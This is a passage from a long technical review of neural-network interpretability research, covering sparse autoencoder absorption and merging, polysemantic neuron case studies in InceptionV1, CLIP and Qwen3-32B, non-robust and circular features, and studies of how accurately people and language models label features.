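Most of the SAEs discussed so far penalize latent activity to encourage sparsity. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Absorption is useful here too, because representing "short" with one latent instead of two lets another latent be among the k. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a variant of this design on artificial data, and in TopK SAEs trained on a language model.

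Some latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and these tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Each pair seems to represent one property that can be positive or negative, which takes two latents because a latent's value normally cannot fall below zero. Sun and colleagues found that the pairs disappear if the SAE allows negative values, so whether such a property counts as one feature or two depends on the SAE's design. Dorrell shows that when the data vary along a single direction, one latent is enough if the property is at its minimum in more than half of the inputs, and otherwise the best solution is two opposite latents.

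A fixed set of directions may also be the wrong way to represent some concepts. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle, as do the months, and years may lie along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on the model Llama-3.1-8B and found that individual latents covered short stretches of such shapes. For years, most of the dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. People use categories like "the 1980s" but rarely need one like "years ending in 7". According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, neither kind of latent is necessarily a unit in the model, since both could be pieces of one continuous representation.

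Training an SAE twice and keeping the latents that appear both times can filter out unstable latents, but it can also keep ones distorted by absorption. Leask and colleagues did this with 3,072 latents, and 94% of those in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that recurring latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly fired on rare spellings or forms of words. This is a good reason to distrust a latent that appears only once. But both runs use the same objective, so if absorption lowers the loss in the first, it will usually do so in the second, and a latent for "starts with S" that misses "short" could appear in both.

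### Children that merge into a parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, to refer to several child concepts merging into a latent for their parent, as when a "fruit" latent represents apple, banana and pear. This has the opposite effect on granularity. In the first-letter experiments, absorption left a general latent too narrow for its word. Here the SAE has only the general latent, which is broader than "apple", "banana" or "pear". Below, "merging" refers to this second sense.

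The paper works out when merging is the cheaper option. Each child's direction is the sum of a shared parent direction and a part of its own with squared length α². Suppose that k children are present in the same activation, and that each active latent costs a fixed price λ, regardless of how strongly it fires. With one latent for each child, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is λk. With only a parent latent, the price is λ, but the children's individual parts are lost, which adds a squared error of α²k. Merging is cheaper when

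λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If α² is 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two children and 0.625 for five. With a single child there is no threshold, because using the parent latent saves nothing and loses information. Merging should therefore be most common among concepts that a model represents at the same time, such as the items on a shopping list. Merging is a less natural explanation for dog breeds, since most sentences about a dog concern only one breed.

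In simulations, the point at which merging became the better of the two strategies was always within 15% of the predicted one. This mainly confirms the algebra, because the simulation compared the same two strategies. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs on similar artificial data, the prediction was accurate to within one step of the sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, the SAE kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's individual parts.

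They then tested SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, on families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched the parent than the children. The parent's advantage tended to be larger in families with a lower predicted threshold. On families not used to develop the measure, the correlation was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, and none of 500 random regroupings gave as strong a correlation. They had originally planned to look at individual latents, but abandoned that plan because family size dominated the results. Adding the parent's direction or a child's direction to the model's activations made the parent word more likely by the same amount. The results are therefore better evidence for a shared direction for each family than for a separate feature for a parent word such as "fruit".

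### Nested dictionaries

The best-known attempt to preserve general latents is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the latents of the previous one, and each has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself. This favors early latents that cover a whole category, because the smaller dictionaries don't have the later latents to handle exceptions.

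In the earlier example, suppose the first group contains only the parent latent, and its reconstruction error has the same weight as that of the full dictionary. If the parent latent does not activate when the child is present, the first group misses both features in those inputs, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. This happens in 10% of inputs, so the expected error grows by 0.10. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.06λ, so it now lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

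The design also has drawbacks. A first group with one latent is a very small dictionary, so hedging should affect it, and the best direction for its latent would tilt towards the child. Zhang and colleagues also predict that nesting makes merging more likely. If the first latent settles on the parent direction, each child needs a further latent only for its individual part, and adding one is worthwhile only when λ is below α². For two children and an α² of 0.5, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, and simulations confirmed a shift in this direction. A Matryoshka SAE might therefore be better at keeping "fruit" whole but worse at separating "apple" from "pear".

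The trade often seems worthwhile in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that Matryoshka designs performed best on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that includes one for absorption, when a moderate number of latents was active. That makes them attractive to anyone who needs a latent to catch every case of a concept. But such a latent is weaker evidence of how the model itself divides things, because, as Shi and colleagues object, the nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance. If a latent fires on every dog, the model may have a feature for "dog", or it may have many narrower features that the first group of latents had to summarise. Telling these apart would take an intervention on the model, like the one that revealed "starts with S" inside the latent for "short".

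## Case reports of features that cut across words or have none

Researchers sometimes publish detailed studies of individual features that no ordinary word fits. These case reports can explain a mismatch better than an overlap score, because researchers have examined what the feature fires on and what the network uses it for. The reports can't show how common the mismatch is, since researchers choose these features because they are surprising and rarely write about a neuron that fires only on dogs.

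### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that it fires on cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these had no subtle property in common, because the artificial images that activated the neuron most strongly contained eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

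They attributed the neuron's response to both cat faces and car fronts to superposition. A network can use one neuron for both because cats and cars rarely appear in the same photograph and other neurons can distinguish them. If so, the pairing is arbitrary, and another network might pair cats with teapots. A new word for "cat faces and car fronts" would not remove the mismatch, because the combination would not be a category for the network either.

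*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector passed its signal to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Cammarata now regards both examples as mistakes. He says his team found that fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat also activate 4e:55, while round things such as balls and wheels push it in the negative direction. After tracing the connections of the supposed dog neurons and switching some of them off, the team concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The car signal passes through them and later separates into circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination as a code for "car", and that he knows of no other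 published circuit of this kind.

If he is right, both features cut across the words for objects, but "V-shaped" and "facing the camera" describe them well. "V-shaped" is a loose description, though, and it is not obvious whether it covers a cat's legs. The explanation for 4e:55 would be easy to test further. A V detector should respond to a plain V on an empty background. A neuron that stores two unrelated features should respond to whiskers or headlights even when no V is present.

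### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe neurons in the image half of CLIP that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and written words. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, describes a neuron that fires on spiders, the written word "spider" and the superhero Spider-Man. Another fires on yellow things and on pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". An English speaker would not call Spider-Man a kind of spider, or the word "lemon" yellow.

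Goh and colleagues studied a neuron for Donald Trump most closely, labelling about 650 images by hand. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. His associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly, as did his slogans. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed its activation well below zero. "Donald Trump" is therefore a good label at a high threshold, but at a lower one the neuron covers something like Trump's political world, which has no everyday name. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, and describe this kind as a landscape of associations with the person as the tallest peak.

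These mixtures affect what the model does. A neuron for finance fires on piggy banks and on the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this neuron to fire. In a similar test, they wrote "iPod" over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. OpenAI also found a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, an association behind racist errors in earlier photo-tagging systems, and a label that named only one of the two would hide this problem.

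Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 neurons. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with parts that made sense, and could not interpret the other 6%. Because the sample is small, the true share of polysemantic neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. The 76% presumably includes neurons like the one for Spider-Man, which don't match a single word, so the share that do match one is presumably lower.

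### Recursive generalization

Recursive generalization is Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. During training, a neuron grows offshoots the way a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is small, but the first and last patterns have nothing obvious in common. A word for this neuron would have to cover both a spelling pattern and a phrase with a particular meaning.

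Recursive generalization and superposition both predict that a neuron will respond to things that look unrelated. Superposition allows any two features that rarely occur together to share a neuron, while under recursive generalization each new case should resemble something the neuron already responds to. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, tracked some of the least readable neurons during training, and reports that they had also spread to cases similar to those they already responded to.

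A few intermediate steps can connect almost anything, so a plausible path may not be the real one. 高 describes a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow or round things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up firing on broccoli. But rapeseed and broccoli are also close botanical relatives, and someone who saw only the finished neuron might have explained it that way. The best evidence is the order in which the responses appear during training, because it can contradict a proposed path. Cammarata says that neurons' growth is now easier to watch and that the idea has held up everywhere he has looked.

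Some neurons have outputs that share an element their inputs lack. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

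Such a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's state, so unrelated inputs can have the same effect. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which lists tokens, so a concept that no token expresses would be hard to see.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

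Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to estimate how common polysemantic neurons are. They estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, counting those with a few minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, so the share of whole neurons with one job on each side would be lower, about 81% if the results for the two poles were independent.

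The figures depend on how strongly a neuron must fire for the response to count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that fires for the *Titanic* and, more weakly, for stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. To use invented numbers, suppose the *Titanic* produces activations of 6 to 10 and the other subjects produce 1 to 4. The neuron then responds to one subject if the cutoff is 5 and to several if it is 1, unless the auditor accepts "travel in the age of steam" as a single subject. Auditors must also decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one subject when a neuron responds to both.

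Whether the cutoff is a percentage of the neuron's maximum or a percentile of its activations also matters. The *Titanic* probably comes up in far less than 1% of ordinary text, so the top 1% of this neuron's activations would mostly be other things. A cutoff at half the maximum would exclude them. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own range of activations. He says when he looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

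Mistakes by auditing tools can make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's firings seemed unrelated but turned out to predict that "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

The 90% figure, like the readability figures for InceptionV1, doesn't measure how many match an existing word. The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" might well count as having one main function with related ones.

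### Tests and criticism of the audit

An accurate description of a neuron should predict what else will activate it. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, describes a test of this on 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used each neuron's description to write new text that should activate it and similar text that should not. Among the descriptions that could be assessed, 76% of the texts that should have activated the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of the texts that should not have. The description was broader than the neuron's strong activations in the other 24% of the first group, and it wrongly excluded the 11% in the second.

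Tigges and colleagues report a higher figure for a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model that read the descriptions could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier because random text is seldom about the same subject. If a neuron fired only on terriers, the label "dog" would still score very well, since few random passages mention dogs. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have a single role or a clearly dominant one, but they accept that some are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

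Tigges and colleagues also give a reason to put less weight on weak activations. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But this is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, and they didn't switch off anything in one group that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that when this group is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of 7.8%.

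The design of mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives mostly legal text, its neurons will fire mostly on legal text, regardless of how they would respond to other text. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when k-means, rather than the model's router, grouped the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

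Other researchers dispute what the audit implies. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who believes researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both figures could be right, since someone could describe most neurons accurately and still not know how they work together to produce an answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs.

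Researchers still disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe them as widespread in language models and use several cooperating AI agents to explain them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons, because she thinks superposition there would cause too much interference. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. If she is right, a model could have clean neurons and still have crowded directions elsewhere.

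### High-low frequency detectors

One group of neurons in the early layers of an image network needed a new name, although early layers are usually easier to describe. Schubert, Voss and Olah (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer that fire when one side of a small patch has a high-frequency pattern and the other side has a low-frequency one. Frequency means how rapidly light and dark alternate across the image. In a portrait photograph of a dog, fur in sharp focus has a high frequency and the blurred lawn behind it has a low one, so the edge of the dog would be a typical case.

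The researchers say they would not have predicted this feature, whereas curve detectors were already familiar from animal brains. According to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item on the study, they examined the neurons with artificial images, real photographs and synthetic patterns that varied one property at a time. They also grouped the neurons that feed into the detectors into two general factors, one for high frequencies and one for low.

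The detectors help later neurons find the boundaries of objects, especially those without a clear line or change of colour. "Edge" is too broad for what they detect, because it also covers a black line on white paper, and "blur" describes only one side of the boundary. Nobody had needed a word for the combination, although one sentence explains it well enough for a reader to recognise new examples.

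Saying that a feature has no word is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it cannot be described. Technically, every feature can be described, because anyone can write down the network's weights. A more useful test is whether a person could predict when the feature fires from a description short enough to understand. For some features, people may pass this test only after practicing with examples, as grandmasters did to learn chess concepts from AlphaZero.

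### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

The best candidates for features with no usable description come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. They studied adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. They argued that networks rely on faint patterns that people don't perceive but that do predict the label.

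They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. With two classes, let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if, on average, its sign agrees with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is also non-robust if this average becomes negative when an adversary makes the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

Suppose a faint texture has a value of 0.5 for every dog and −0.5 for every cat, and an invisible change to a photograph can shift that value by up to 0.8. The texture identifies dogs perfectly in unaltered photographs. After the worst change, a dog's value falls to −0.3, which counts as evidence of a cat.

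To test whether such patterns exist in real photographs, the researchers changed each training image slightly until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures would look mislabelled, such as dogs labelled as cats. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, the network classified about 63% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they instead replaced each class with one fixed other class, so that anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, the network still classified about 44% correctly.

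Later work limits the conclusion. In a reply published in 2019, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of an image. These features may be shortcuts for classification, which would make them poor candidates for natural abstractions. The experiments show that patterns can be useful to a network while looking like noise to people. But none involved isolating a single pattern and trying to describe it, so they do not rule out a description.

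### Circles and curves

Some concepts look strange only when researchers examine one direction at a time. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied features that need more than one dimension. They excluded pairs of one-dimensional features that vary independently or never occur together, because those can be treated separately without losing anything. By this standard, the days of the week need more than one dimension.

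In some networks, the directions for the seven days of the week lie in one plane, and rotating one gives the next day, according to the podcast notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. If the days are evenly spaced, each step is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. With Monday at 0 degrees, Saturday is at about 257.1, and two more steps reach 360, which is Monday again. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle inside two language models, and the answers to questions such as "two days from Monday" changed accordingly.

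Suppose a researcher measured only the direction pointing at Monday. The activation would be positive for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday and negative for the other four days. English has no word for those three days, so the feature would seem to have no name, even though "day of the week" names the whole circle. That label would still leave out which day the model is representing and how it gets from one day to another.

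*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks when it continues text with lines of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position on a curve that twists through several dimensions, and individual latents cover overlapping stretches of this curve. It compares this position with the line width to calculate how much room is left, then compares that room with the length of the next word. If a line has room for 60 characters and already has 54, "elephant" has to go on the next line. There is no everyday word for being 54 characters into a line, but "characters since the last line break" describes the feature exactly.

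A model may also need several dimensions to represent an object. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, notes on an interview with Dan Balsam of Goodfire, describes a rabbit feature in vision models that occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. OpenAI suspected something similar in CLIP. The model often recognised photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a neuron for San Francisco or break it down into concepts such as "California" and "city". They thought the model might represent it as a direction or a more complex shape.

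### Latents without a biological annotation

Biologists have named many parts of proteins and genomes, so researchers can check latents against these names, much as Bau and colleagues checked neurons against Broden. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences, and compared the latents with annotations from the Swiss-Prot database. In the layer with the most matches, 2,548 of 10,240 latents were strongly associated with known concepts such as binding sites.

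Of the other three quarters, some may be products of the SAE's training, such as split or absorbed latents, and others may reflect gaps in the database, so they are not necessarily new biology. One latent for a known motif, for example, fired on a protein for which Swiss-Prot did not list the motif but another database did. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe latents from the proteins that activated them, and some of these descriptions predicted activations on other proteins even when the latent matched no annotation. Laboratory experiments would be needed to find out whether such a latent corresponds to anything that matters in a cell.

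An annotation can also separate things that a model groups together. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, and found a latent that fires on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial ones. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria copy from viruses and keep as a record of past infections. The spacers count as false positives under the annotation "prophage". But both come from viruses, so "DNA of viral origin" may be a better label for the latent.

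## How well people and language models can name a feature

Specialists chose the features in the case reports and studied them closely, but most features get far less attention. Usually a language model, or occasionally a volunteer, looks at a few examples of what activates a feature and writes a phrase to describe it. How often that phrase is right depends heavily on which features the researchers pick and how they check the answer.

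### Pointing to a feature and describing it

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand the features of six vision transformers, image models that process a picture as a grid of small patches. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from images with class labels. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

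The researchers trained an SAE on each model. They took 559 photographs, each from a different broad class, and for each one picked the three latents that contributed most to a classifier's prediction. They left out latents that fired on more than 10% of all patches. This gave them between 545 and 1,305 latents per model.

Participants saw one artificial image and nine photographs that all strongly activated a latent, along with heatmaps of where it fired. In one task, they clicked on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the latent to fire. In the other, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed quality checks.

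To score a click, let p be the share of the photograph's pixels where the latent fires less strongly than at the click, and m the share where it fires less strongly than its average for that photograph. A click above the average scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m)

and a click below it scores 0.5 · p/m. If the latent fires mainly in one small area, m might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.9 then scores 0.75. A random click would average 0.35 on that photograph, compared with 0.5 when m is 0.5, so the scale is slightly harder on latents that fire in small areas.

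The descriptions had two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the latent fired most, and mismatched descriptions average 0.19 on it. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

| Model | Learned from | Pointing (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
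|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size, on both tasks. Models that were better at classifying or segmenting images did not have features that were easier to understand. Training on captions did not clearly help either, since people described the features of CLIP and SigLIP about as well as those of the DINO models. This is some evidence against the idea that learning from human language is enough to make individual features match words.

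People's confidence in their labels was a poor guide to accuracy. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement, and it correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

Plausibility is also a poor measure of granularity, since it uses only images that strongly activate the latent. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside model such as CLIP cannot directly establish whether a description is correct.

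### Broad categories matter more than fine ones

People did better with models whose features fired in small, well-defined areas. Across the six models, this property correlated at 0.91 with the pointing score and 0.99 with plausibility. People can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it fires on an animal's ear than when it fires across half the picture.

The other good predictor was agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. On one set of judgments, its correlation with each of the three scores was about 0.85. Agreement on fine judgments, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, had no statistically significant correlation with any of the scores, with values ranging from −0.47 to 0.26.

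A model that arranges broad categories differently from people may well have more features that cut across words such as "animal" and "plant", and those features would be hard to describe. The study does not test this explanation directly. With only six models, it also cannot separate the effect of coarse agreement from the effect of firing in small areas. On a second set of coarse judgments, the correlations ranged from 0.6 to 0.71 and were not significant.

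### Why multiple-choice tests gave inflated scores

In earlier multiple-choice studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and others, participants saw images that strongly activated a neuron and images that barely did, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. People can often answer correctly without understanding the neuron. For example, if every image that barely activates the neuron shows corn, and one of the new images does too, they can rule that one out.

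Colin and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's range. Because these images provide almost no information about the neuron, participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another image model, ViT-B/32.

The effect differs in size between models, so it can change their ranking. The original study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 was more than 26 points above its own baseline, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50.

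### Labels written by language models

Human volunteers cannot label millions of features. In 2023 Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 generated a short explanation of each neuron from passages that strongly activated it. A language model then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

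Predicting every activation is expensive, so researchers now mostly use simpler tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use three common ones:

- In fuzzing, a judge model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether these are the tokens that activated the feature.
- In detection, it decides whether a passage activates the feature at all.
- The embedding score needs no judge, and measures whether the label is closer in meaning to activating passages than to others.

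The choice of examples has also changed. Kim and colleagues give one of their labelling models 20 passages for each latent, five from each quarter of the latent's activation range, so that the passages include weak activations as well as strong ones. Other researchers train a model to write a label from the latent's direction alone.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can be broader or narrower than the feature it names, and the feature's strongest activations may not reveal either error. In the earlier collection of 10,000 images, 500 of which show dogs, someone might label two features "dog" because the images that activate each one most strongly all show dogs.

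| Feature labelled "dog" | Label is | Wrong predictions | Chance that five random images reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 55 terriers | too broad | 445 firings that never happen | 20% |
| Fires on 500 dogs and 1,000 other furry animals | too narrow | 1,000 firings missed | 41% |

Adding five random images to the test often reveals neither error. The chance of finding the first error is 1 − (1 − 0.0445)⁵, or about 20%.

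Labels are harder to check in text because most words are rare. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random. If "2001" occurs in one passage in a thousand, the five random passages have a 0.5% chance of including it. A label that is wrong about half of what it covers can therefore get a perfect score.

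In practice, some labels are broader than the features they name. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and the label "stop" scores highly for it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent for the programming language Dart with the public label "web development instructions". Texts written to fit this label did not activate the latent. Another latent was labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

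Writing new text from a label, as *SAEExplainer* does, is a good way to test whether the label is too broad. To detect a label that is too narrow, researchers have to start from the feature and search for everything that activates it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether labels were too broad or too narrow for 300 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues had labelled. They chose these from the best-scoring 0.6%, which had scores of at least 0.8. To test for breadth, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To test for narrowness, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

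On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the cases its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the cases on which the neuron fired. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the definitions used here.) Both errors were therefore common even among the best labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired for Wednesday and in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, but not for Thursday. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a higher threshold might have made some labels look less narrow. Within this group, labels with higher original scores were not more accurate.

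They also tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's answers. For example, they replaced neurons' activations for one number with those for another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Neurons selected by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones in every task except those involving numbers.

Some labels are too vague to determine how much they cover. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza ingredients or all Italian food. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", might also include question marks. Neither label specifies a level of granularity, so anyone testing it has to choose one.

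### High scores without learning

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a good score shows that a model has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random versions. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced the input with noise, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation.

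This seems to be because latents from random models tend to fire on just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label and the labels easy to check. In trained models, latents fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while latents in random models did not become more complex.

A latent that fires only on the token "dog" matches a written word perfectly, but it may not fire on "puppy" or "terrier". Simpler features therefore score higher, and a high average score is not evidence that a model has learned the categories named in its labels. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones. Bricken and colleagues had found that scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one, which fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap is wider in small models.

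### Accurate labels that hide a mismatch

Several features can share an accurate label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. According to the experts' notes, some of these fired mainly in algebra or scientific writing, so the short label covered more than those latents responded to.

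The labels overlap, so the average label provides only 6.65 of the roughly 9.5 bits (log₂ 722) needed to pick out one of 722 latents. The missing 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven latents. The collection probably overstates the problem, because most of its common labels concern grammar, such as singular and plural nouns and verbs. Some repetition is also natural when the latents come from many layers of the same two models. Even so, a reader told that a model "used its plural-noun feature" can't tell which latent that was.

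Detection scores test each label only against its own feature, so they can't show whether the label also fits similar features. McCann proposes taking passages that activate only one of two similar latents and asking a judge to tell from the label which latent each passage activates. If both latents respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, which is chance. He has not yet tried the test.

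Comparing similar features can also reveal gaps in what they cover. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers use DECODE, a tool they developed for inspecting labels, on an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-9B. One researcher noticed a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that fired on "state". The first seemed to cover every word with this prefix except "state", so the boundary between the two was arbitrary. Each label looked accurate on its own, and the researcher found the problem only by reading the two latents' examples side by side.

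This looks like the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found with "short". The three researchers found only 18 to 57 of the SAE's 16,384 latents in pairs with this kind of fault. The true number could be higher, because by default DECODE only offers pairs of latents with fairly similar directions. The latent for "short" was nearly perpendicular to the direction for "starts with S", so DECODE could easily have missed a case like that.

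### The share of features with an accurate name

Estimates of how many features have an accurate label vary widely. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 200 random latents from an SAE with about 262,000 latents, trained on a 27-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3. For 155 of them (77.5%), the passages that activated the latent most had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the existing label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the whole sample) and inaccurate for 22.

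The DECODE results are more favourable. Depending on which of the three researchers was judging, 45% to 51% of the latents were well explained and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. Most of the rest had a label that missed something, such as a shared spelling or subject. The researchers disagreed mainly about how strict to be. Kim and colleagues used examples from each latent's whole range of activation, which should make a coherent pattern harder to find. Their higher share of well-explained latents must therefore have another cause, such as the different SAE or a more generous standard.

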